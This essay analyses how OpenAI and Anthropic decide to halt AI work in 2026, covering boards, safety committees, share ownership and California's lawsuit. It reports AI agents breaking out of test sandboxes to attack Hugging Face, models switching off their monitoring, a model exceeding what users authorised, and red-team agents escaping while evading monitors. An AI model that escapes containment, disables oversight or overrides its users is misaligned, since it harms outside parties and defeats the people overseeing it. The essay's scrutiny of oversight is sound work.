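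### Who can stop a model

The chief executive or his designee makes most halt decisions at OpenAI, advised by the internal Safety Advisory Group. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, OpenAI promises to document why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, drawing on the group's recommendations. Each model released under the framework should therefore have a written explanation of the decision.

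Since the summer of 2026, on-call teams have also been able to stop some work. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If the teams can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Because they don't have to decide whether the work is worth the risk, there is little room for anyone's shares in OpenAI to influence them.

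The Safety and Security Committee ranks above management. OpenAI created it in May 2024, after the resignations of Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had jointly led a team working on AI risk. Leike said the company was letting safety "take a backseat to shiny products". According to Associated Press' *OpenAI establishes safety committee as new artificial intelligence model begins training* (2024), the committee could only advise the board, and its first job was to recommend better safeguards within 90 days. Its members included Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo, the former Sony lawyer Nicole Seligman and four of OpenAI's own experts. Altman was therefore helping to advise the board on his own safety decisions.

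Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, joined a few weeks later, Peters reports in *Former head of NSA joins OpenAI board*. That September, OpenAI turned the committee into an independent oversight body with authority to delay launches, according to Peters in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*. Altman left it, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it.

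The committee's clearest power is over releases. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the committee can "oversee and review" OpenAI's technology development and can stop a new product. It is less clear whether the committee could cancel a training run or a test on its own authority. This gap mattered in July 2026, when a test caused harm that a veto over releases could not have prevented.

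### The attorneys general's conditions

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, which can raise money more easily. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept the right to appoint the company's directors. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) put the Foundation's share of the company at about 26%, worth $130 billion. Microsoft received 27%, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025).

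The attorneys general of Delaware and California had both examined the plan, and they let it go ahead in return for 20 concessions. The most important, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the conversion, is a rule about safety and security issues. Under the conditions that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the company's directors must consider only its mission on these issues and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The rule also covers decisions connected with the Safety and Security Committee.

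On safety and security issues, this frees OpenAI's directors from the conflicting obligations that directors of a public benefit corporation normally face. They can't be accused of neglecting shareholders if they vote to halt a profitable launch, nor can they cite revenue as a reason to continue.

The rule has limits, though. Outsiders can't see what a director weighs, and a director who privately owns shares still has a conflict of interest. The mission is also broad enough to allow commercial arguments. A director could say that revenue pays for safety research, or that a halt would give the lead to a less careful rival. Altman and Pachocki have argued that the future is safer if many people have access to powerful AI, so even a release could count as a safety measure. The rule binds the board, so Altman has to follow it when he votes as a director, but it isn't clear that he has to when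 he accepts a risk as chief executive.

Delaware's conditions require at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, to stay off the company's board from October 2026, according to the Delaware Attorney General's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). They also give the Foundation access to the company's models and employees, and give the state advance notice of major governance changes.

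Two directors is a small number, and Taylor chairs both boards. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because nobody had ever seen it impose its values on the business. The Foundation is also a very large shareholder. If it still owned 26% at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, its stake would be worth $364 billion, though sales of new shares have probably reduced the percentage. A committee member who stops a launch may therefore reduce the endowment of the charity she helps run. California's rule requires the company's directors to ignore that loss, because the Foundation is a stockholder like any other.

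OpenAI doesn't appear to have published what it pays the committee's members or whether they own shares. Without that information, outsiders can't say how independent the members are. Their relationships give only a rough idea. D'Angelo, for instance, ran an AI product of his own when he joined.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped develop a standard method of training models on human feedback, and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He is also a nonvoting observer on the company's board. Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation* lists the same arrangement for Kolter, so the appointment seems to have provided the second outside director Delaware required, about seven weeks before the deadline.

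Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He described these figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. He thinks the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to make the risk acceptable. He said that he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and asked people to judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

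Such opinions aren't a conflict of interest by Bero and Grundy's standard, since he gains nothing if the danger is real. His old ties to OpenAI are more relevant, because he worked there when the company began giving employees a stake in its profits, and neither his statement nor the Foundation's announcement mentions whether he has one. He may also come to have a reputational interest, since someone who joins a company to make it safer will want to believe he has succeeded.

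Christiano remains a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests AI models. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported criticism that AI companies recruit officials to influence regulation. To address this, he recuses himself at the centre from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The wider recusal makes sense because a harsh or lenient report on a competitor's model would also affect OpenAI. But it doesn't obviously cover general standards for the whole industry, and he still knows what he learned from testing other companies' models. The government also loses one of the few experts who can evaluate models.

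### The halts and the money

The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) dates OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack to 21 July. The financial figures are less certain because most come from unnamed sources. The Business Times published *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026) in August, and Axios put annual recurring revenue near $70 billion on 29 September. The same day, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors.

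| Date in 2026 | Halt decisions and incidents | Money |
|---|---|---|
| March | | Valuation of $852 billion |
| July | Agents attack Hugging Face; OpenAI restricts its research systems and pauses some training | |
| 7 August | OpenAI slows work on Astra | |
| 13 August | | Revenue reported above $40 billion a year |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week training pause; its largest planned run stays on hold | |
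| 28 August | The large run restarts | |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" for hacking and judges it safe to release | |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra goes to the first customers | |
| 20 September | A research model reaches the internet; OpenAI pauses training again | |
| 28 September | The press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| 29 September | | Round at about $1.4 trillion and revenue near $70 billion reported |
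| 1 October | Training resumes | |
| 23 October | OpenAI discloses that training has resumed | |
| 16 November | California sues | The state asks the court to take profits from OpenAI |

### August: two pauses and a release

In July OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. Agents running on them broke out of the closed test environment, connected to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

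OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. OpenAI delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Fortune reported that work on customer products continued in the meantime.

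OpenAI slowed Astra's release for a different reason. Early tests suggested that Astra, which had played no part in the attack, might reach the Critical level for hacking, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the release might be delayed. A White House official said that OpenAI had told the administration voluntarily.

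The evidence for these halts was good. The July attack hit an outside company, which could confirm it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protections and, in a separate test, went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of an operating system. In another evaluation, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI was reporting those flaws to the software's maintainers, who can check independently whether they are real.

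Outsiders know much less about the cost. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", but the only figure it gave was the computing overhead of its new monitoring. Outsiders also don't know who made the decisions. In both posts the company wrote "we" throughout and didn't mention the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group or the committee.

The restart and the release deserve the same scrutiny as the halts. OpenAI justified releasing Astra mainly with its own tests. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that got past the model therefore fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%, and further filters are supposed to catch some of the rest. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6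 Sol took that chance in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

That is a large improvement, but a model that behaves well in one kind of test can behave badly elsewhere. OpenAI later disclosed that its models, reportedly including Astra, had switched off monitoring while working. Readers would not have expected this from the tests described in September.

The committee presumably played a part in the release, at least. Сизов (2026) writes in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, that the committee has the final say on new models such as Astra. If so, its members either approved the release or let it pass. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents, and OpenAI did not answer when TechCrunch asked for his view. Christiano had no vote on the release because he joined six days after the first customers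 got the model.

### September: another pause and GPT-6.1

Twenty-three days after the large run restarted, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI said it contained the incident. It then paused training of its most capable models, and this time also stopped using them internally.

The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During that time, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services, escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses they found, and that the exercise revealed no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from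 its monitors. Training and internal use resumed on 1 October.

One of those flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Its developers have since published a record of the flaw and released a corrected version. This confirms that the flaw was real, but doesn't show how many others the agents missed.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during their pilot review. One could have let an agent take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, so its decision to resume training relied on patches that only it had checked.

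OpenAI disclosed the restart three weeks after it happened. The pause had probably already ended when the House Democrats asked Altman to keep it in place until independent oversight existed.

On 28 September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what its users had authorised. These reports concerned the public release. OpenAI's staff may still use the model, since the company resumed internal use of its frontier models three days later.

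As in August, no public document appears to record what the committee did about the pause, the restart or GPT-6.1. Christiano had joined less than three weeks before the shelving, but that doesn't show he was responsible, since management could have made all of these decisions without him.

### Safety first, or self-protection

There is a fair case that OpenAI put safety ahead of money. It slowed Astra because of test results, before the model had harmed anyone. It held back its largest planned training run and dropped a product the day before the press reported that the company was asking investors for $30 billion. It also restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and warned everyone else that safety checks might interrupt legitimate work. Customers will notice those interruptions, so this drawback is easier to confirm than the delays to research.

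However, both training pauses came after agents had escaped. Carrying on as usual after the Hugging Face attack would have risked lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers, so pausing would have protected shareholders as well as the public.

A short pause can also cost very little. Suppose OpenAI has annual revenue of $70 billion and its next model would add, for illustration, a fifth of that, or $14 billion a year. An 11-day delay would then cost about $0.42 billion in revenue (14 × 11/365). At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, a 1% fall would cost shareholders $14 billion. The pause pays for itself if it makes such a fall just 3 percentage points less likely, since 0.42/14 = 3%. Another public hacking incident during the funding round could easily have lowered the valuation by more than 1%.

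Shelving a model costs more than pausing training. On the same assumptions, holding one back for six months costs $7 billion, so shareholders would benefit only if the halt made the 1% fall at least 50 percentage points less likely. Shelving GPT-6.1 is therefore better evidence of restraint than either training pause, provided OpenAI keeps it off the market for long. Self-interest could still explain the decision, because an agent that does things its user hasn't authorised is a defective product, and few businesses would want to run one on their own computers.

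OpenAI's reported revenue and valuation rose sharply during the halts, which makes it hard to argue that the company gave up a great deal. The increase doesn't rule out some loss from the halts, because Astra's release in early September probably accounts for part of it.

These facts don't show which motive prevailed, because after July both were reasons to halt. The answer would be clearer if OpenAI stopped something profitable that had not yet embarrassed it, or if minutes showed the committee overruling managers who wanted to go on. What the company did before July is more telling. In its August post, it acknowledged that it had monitored the work it considered most dangerous, but not every training run or test in which models used tools. It also said that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack, but it ran the test without them.

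The testers may have had a scientific reason to switch off refusals, because a test of how well a model can hack gives a misleadingly low result if the model refuses to try. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that watches for agents leaving the test environment, since testers can still measure what the agents can do inside the environment with the monitor on.

### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November and called the Hugging Face attack "the predictable result" of a company culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

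He alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping before they reached Hugging Face. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists other incidents from the complaint, including one in June 2026 in which OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites. OpenAI announced no pause that month. If its managers knew about the Australian incident at the time, the lack of a pause would strongly support the view that the company halts only when the public is watching. If they discovered it during the review they began after July, the delay shows poor monitoring instead.

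According to the complaint, OpenAI also lost control of agents during testing on more than 80 occasions. OpenAI itself gave the state this number, but it covers incidents of very different severity and is not a count of cyberattacks. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and how carefully it looked for such incidents, since a company that looks carefully will find more of them.

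OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told CBS News that California seemed to be singling out OpenAI for a problem that all the major AI developers had found. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem and would keep working with the attorney general. But the state alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

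Pusateri's point somewhat weakens the charge about culture. If agents escape at every leading developer, the cause may be an unsolved technical problem, and OpenAI's attitude would matter less. But every developer could also be hurrying for the same commercial reasons. And a developer that runs a dangerous test with weak containment is still at fault if other developers' containment is also weak.

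The state claims that OpenAI broke the law against unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices and that its testing is a public nuisance. A judge can rule on both claims by examining how OpenAI secured its tests, what harm the tests risked and what the company told the public. Neither claim seems to depend on whether managers cut corners to grow faster or made mistakes, so the court may never have to decide what OpenAI's culture was. Because the claims rest on general state law, the suit may also not test the rule that directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests.

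Bonta has conflicting interests. He negotiated the 2025 conditions, so if OpenAI's safety governance has failed, critics could blame him for accepting weak ones, and suing helps him answer them. But the state's budget gives him a reason to leave OpenAI alone. The Los Angeles Times reported that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn a state deficit into a surplus. A government that sues one of its best sources of revenue probably takes its case seriously, though it may still be wrong.

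The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations by each of two defendants, the total would be $400,000, which would hardly matter to OpenAI. The total would be much larger if the court counted each user reached by a misleading statement as a separate violation. The state also wants the company to surrender profits from the alleged misconduct, which would reduce the reward for taking risks with other people's safety. But it would be hard to work out how much of OpenAI's profit came from careless testing.

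An injunction could change more. Bonk (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* that the state wants OpenAI to monitor its models and test them in secure environments. A court order requiring this would limit when the company may run a test, and OpenAI's managers could not waive those limits to save money. No court had ruled on any of the claims when the suit was reported.

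The Safety and Security Committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation, one of the two named defendants. If the case reaches discovery, California could ask for the committee's minutes from August and September. The minutes would show whether its members voted on Astra or GPT-6.1, what evidence they saw, and whether anyone brought up the funding round.

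## Anthropic, 2026: calling for a slowdown while preparing to sell shares

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the whole AI industry to slow down in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Unlike OpenAI's pauses, which stopped only its own work, this slowdown would also apply to Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic was already preparing to sell shares to the public. It had announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

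In February Anthropic had also withdrawn a promise to halt on its own if its safeguards weren't ready. It is easy to suspect that the company favors a halt only when its rivals, and not Anthropic, would lose money.

### Trustees without shares

Anthropic's founders worked at OpenAI until 2020. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), they left because they worried that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely. They structured Anthropic so that people without shares in the company choose most of its directors.

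As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance several interests. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed publicly on 26 October, lists the financial interests of shareholders, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors with that much to balance can defend almost any decision about a risky model. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this balance, not people harmed by a model. OpenAI's directors have a stricter rule that requires them to ignore shareholders' financial interests on safety and security issues.

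It therefore matters who the directors are. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single special share, Class T, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, or four of seven directors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Shareholders elect the other three, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The Trust is meant to have five trustees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Its trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Anthropic describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", and the Class T share pays nothing, so a trustee who picks cautious directors shouldn't lose money if the company earns less.

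The trust's influence is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* (NDTV Profit) points out that they cannot dismiss Amodei themselves. They would have to choose directors willing to do it, and those directors would risk the kind of revolt by staff and investors that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023.

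The trustees also have a more direct say under Anthropic's safety policy, which requires their approval for some decisions that rely on what competitors are doing, but Anthropic wrote the policy and can change it.

The directors, unlike the trustees, may have a financial stake. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Financial Express reported that a $3 million share purchase involving Liddell had been proposed, and that Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, had 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000 at the offering price. It also reported that a charitable fund Hastings set up was interested in buying up to $300 million more. These may be small sums for rich people, but it would be simple to bar members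 of a safety committee from buying shares in the company whose models they oversee.

### The founders' share

The prospectus also gives Anthropic's seven co-founders a special share, Class F, with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters but no vote in elections for the trust's directors. Any four of the seven can decide how to use it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before, and that the aim was to help insulate them from outside shareholders. Large business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which normally have no vote.

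This should help if Anthropic wants to delay a model and outside investors object. But the founders are also large shareholders. Each held about 240 million shares before the offering, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. The Straits Times reported that a founder who sells too many shares can lose her place in the group that controls the Class F share. She therefore has to keep a financial interest in Anthropic to keep her say in that vote.

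The founders have pledged 80% of their Anthropic equity to charity. Suppose a delayed launch cuts the share price by 10%. A founder with $20 billion of shares would lose $2 billion on paper, but only $400 million of that would come from the shares she intended to keep. That is still a lot of money, and she may also mind losing the other $1.6 billion, which would have gone to causes she cares about. The pledge makes her less likely to approve a launch to get richer, but she still has a reason to want the share price to rise.

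It is less clear who can overrule the trust. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It called this a failsafe, because nobody had tried such a structure before. Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the new prospectus in his newsletter, thezvi, and concludes that the founders and employees can now overrule the trust if they act together.

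The prospectus's cover page is consistent with his reading but doesn't establish it. It says the trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove Anthropic's directors, which leaves room for exceptions. It also says a new Class E stock lets employees vote "only on certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as specified protections. Mowshowitz adds that employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

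If he is right, the founders alone can't override the trustees, but they would need to persuade people who work for them and mostly own shares too. The trust would then be a good defence against impatient investors but a weaker one against Anthropic's own leaders.

### What investors were told

Anthropic tells investors in the prospectus that its structure may lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests" and reduce the value of their shares. It gives the example of Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that it offered only through a limited access programme. It also says it chose not to develop image and video generators, which it calls "commercially attractive", so it could use its computing power for research and safety.

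Restricting Mythos Preview is better evidence than leaving out video that Anthropic will give up sales for safety, because Anthropic already had a product that customers wanted. Leaving out video might simply have been a sensible use of scarce computers that could instead run its profitable coding tools. Neither example shows what Anthropic would do if a delay threatened most of its revenue.

The filing also contains 93 pages of risk factors, compared with 38 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. One is that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, called the disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thought that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly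 and plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

The quoted passages support parts of both readings. Anthropic explicitly raises the possibility of extinction and warns that its models might resist shutdown or conceal their objectives. But it attaches conditions, such as misuse or a high degree of autonomy, and much of the section covers topics like chip supplies and cloud contracts.

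The warnings aren't strong evidence of candour, because a company is harder to sue over a risk it has disclosed. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the finance professor Jay Ritter, who says that long lists of risks are common in such filings. The warnings do reduce the legal risk of a future halt or delay, because an investor who bought shares after reading the prospectus can't easily claim that Anthropic hid the possibility.

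### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sorted models into safety levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. The company promised to pause training of more powerful models if its safeguards for the next level weren't ready. With narrow exceptions, this promise applied regardless of what competitors were doing.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which are published plans for improving safeguards, and on Risk Reports about the company's models.

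Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone if the company stopped training while its competitors raced ahead. The argument is that careful developers who stopped would let careless ones set the pace, and would lose the chance to study the most advanced systems. That could well be true, but every developer without a clear lead can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, none of them will stop.

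The change also gives Anthropic's leaders more discretion. They can check whether safeguards are ready against a list written in advance, but to decide whether a lead is "significant", they have to compare their own models with competitors' unreleased ones, which they mostly can't see. Executives with $20 billion of shares could easily, and perhaps sincerely, conclude that the lead is too small to allow a pause.

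Chris Painter of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, raised a different objection in the same TIME article. He worried that the danger might rise gradually, without any single moment that sets off an alarm. The old policy was meant to create such moments by forcing a public decision if Anthropic failed to meet a fixed requirement.

Anthropic had announced $30 billion of new investment earlier that month. Its investors would presumably prefer a company that hadn't promised to stop, but this doesn't show that they asked for the change. Early drafts of the policy would show when Anthropic began to consider the change, and the trust's minutes might show whether the trustees objected.

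### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Kaplan's argument allows for a slowdown that everyone joins, and Amodei called for one in a September essay. The essay's main claim, quoted in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026), is that if slowing down gained an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and developers used the time to advance alignment, "we could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong".

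A slowdown doesn't gain any time if developers outside it carry on, and extra time is wasted if researchers don't know how to make progress on alignment. Specialists can debate both points without knowing the size of Amodei's financial stake in Anthropic.

*Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026) reports that Amodei proposed three steps. First, AI companies would accept embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to the companies' systems and staff. Second, the industry would coordinate the pace of progress. Third, governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

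According to Boston 25 News, Amodei also gave a more specific warning that month. He thought that within a year, and perhaps within six months, an AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents to seize control of the whole internet. Evaluators can test parts of this, for example by measuring how well agents coordinate and spread through a closed copy of a large network. People can also compare the forecast with what models can do in September 2027, though imperfectly, because he said what AI *could* be capable of and didn't predict an attack.

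### Would a slowdown serve Anthropic?

The charge against Amodei is that Anthropic leads the industry, that a slowdown would burden its rivals more than Anthropic, and that this is why he asked for one. Some people would add that nobody should believe what he says about the danger. Some of these claims are much more plausible than others, so they need separate answers.

It isn't clear that Anthropic was leading when the essay appeared. Mowshowitz writes that it struggled in the third quarter, when users disliked several of its models and OpenAI's Astra impressed people. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported that Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% over the quarter, compared with 145% in the quarter before. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which Mowshowitz considers clearly the best model available. Amodei presumably knew it was coming.

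A company that has fallen behind would also benefit from a slowdown, though, because it would have more time to catch up. Critics could therefore accuse almost any developer of wanting a slowdown for commercial reasons, so the accusation is little help in judging a particular company.

A slowdown would probably cost Anthropic less if its competitors slowed down too. More than 80% of its revenue in the last quarter before the filing came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. 80% of the third quarter's revenue of about $17 billion would be about $13.6 billion. If Anthropic alone released no models for six months, it could lose much of that revenue to competitors with newer ones. It would probably keep most of it if nobody released anything, because customers would have no newer models to buy.

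So Anthropic has a strong financial reason to prefer a joint slowdown to stopping alone. That supports the charge, but an honest company would have the same preference, because stopping alone might ruin it without making the public much safer.

A slowdown limited to the big American developers could hurt Anthropic badly. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by only about four months. If closed models stopped improving and open models kept improving at the same rate, the open models would catch up in about four months. Moonshot, a Chinese company, already offers an open model at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. But a global slowdown that also bound Moonshot would protect Anthropic from cheap competition. The details of any rule that Anthropic lobbies for will therefore be better evidence of its motives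 than a general call to slow down.

Anthropic would also have to keep paying for computers. News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) puts its commitments for computing capacity and infrastructure at about $895.4 billion, with $70 billion due within 12 months. A year of revenue at the third quarter's rate would be $68 billion, so if growth stopped, revenue wouldn't cover those payments, even before salaries. Anthropic could use some of the idle training computers to serve customers, but only if demand for its existing models kept growing.

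On the other hand, Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and the share sale was due to raise another $79 billion. Together these would cover about three years of computing bills at the coming year's rate. OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 to sell shares to the public, according to Yeni Şafak, so it might have to raise money during a slowdown. Anthropic's ability to outlast competitors is probably the strongest financial evidence for the charge.

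None of this establishes why Amodei wrote the essay. He and his co-founders were worried about the danger when they left OpenAI, before Anthropic had a product to protect, so he probably didn't invent the worry for the share sale. But that doesn't explain why he asked for a slowdown that September. The attacks by OpenAI's agents that summer or Anthropic's difficult quarter could explain the timing.

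Even if he had written it entirely for money, his claim about the danger could still be true. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle described how both groups supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the laws brought them customers. The bootleggers' profits had no bearing on whether Sunday drinking was harmful.

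Some people with the opposite financial interest agree with Amodei. Most of the OpenAI employees who petitioned for a slowdown own shares in OpenAI, a competitor he supposedly wanted to hold back. Paul Christiano, who had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, is also worried about losing control of AI. They could all be wrong, since researchers in this field know one another and read the same papers, but they probably don't hold these views to help Anthropic sell shares.

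### Three tests of a proposal

Outsiders can examine the terms of Amodei's proposal even if they can't know his motives. A call for restraint is more credible if the person making it would lose something by it, if it binds that person first, and if outsiders can check whether that person complies.

The embedded evaluators do fairly well on these tests. Anthropic gave METR staff employee-like access in October, although it told employees not to discuss model architectures with them. Giving this access is a real risk for Anthropic, because evaluators could leak secrets worth a lot of money or find problems that delay a launch. Outsiders can ask METR whether it has the promised access, but they can't easily tell what it isn't allowed to see.

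Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept the evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. This fits the policy change in February. There may be no better way to arrange a joint slowdown, since treaties that limit weapons normally take effect for all parties together. But Anthropic gives up almost nothing by calling for a slowdown if it doesn't have to slow down until its competitors do.

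Checking compliance would also require defining a slowdown. A rule might cap the computing power used in a training run, or require three months of outside tests before the company's own staff use a new model. Evaluators inside the companies could verify either rule. "Pacing" without a number is much harder to check, because a company can describe any late product as restraint.

### Musk and the 2023 pause letter

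Elon Musk's support for an earlier pause does badly on the same tests. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. Musk signed it. He had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month but didn't announce it until July.

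The pause would have barely slowed xAI. The company was just starting to hire researchers and buy chips, which the letter didn't ask anyone to stop. When xAI released its first model, Grok, that November, it acknowledged that GPT-4 was still better. So xAI could have trained Grok without breaking the pause, and the six months would have been over before the release. But OpenAI would have had to stop work on any successor to GPT-4, which would have given Musk half a year to catch up.

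The letter asked for a public and verifiable pause, so outsiders could in principle have checked compliance. But xAI would have complied without changing its plans.

This is good evidence that Musk had a conflict of interest, but it doesn't count against the letter, which he didn't write. The other signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who weren't building competitors to OpenAI. The sensible response was to ignore Musk's signature and judge the letter by its argument.

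His reaction to Amodei's essay in 2026 was "Dario is right", according to ANI. By then he had interests on both sides. xAI, now part of his company SpaceX, competes with Anthropic and might benefit from a chance to catch up. But Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion for computing power over terms extending into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. A slowdown that made it harder for Anthropic to pay could cost him more than he gained from it. His three-word endorsement is weak evidence in any case, and his conflicting interests make it hard to know how much to discount it.

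### A resignation before the shares vested

A few days before Amodei's essay, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported in September 2026 that he had left before his equity vested. Anthropic was about to go public, so if he had stayed, he could probably have sold it fairly soon. An employee who left with 10,000 unvested shares would have given up $830,000 at the offering price.

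His resignation is good evidence that he meant what he said. Someone who only wanted to make money would have waited. He also has less reason than his former colleagues to protect Anthropic's share price, so people can be less skeptical of what he says about the company.

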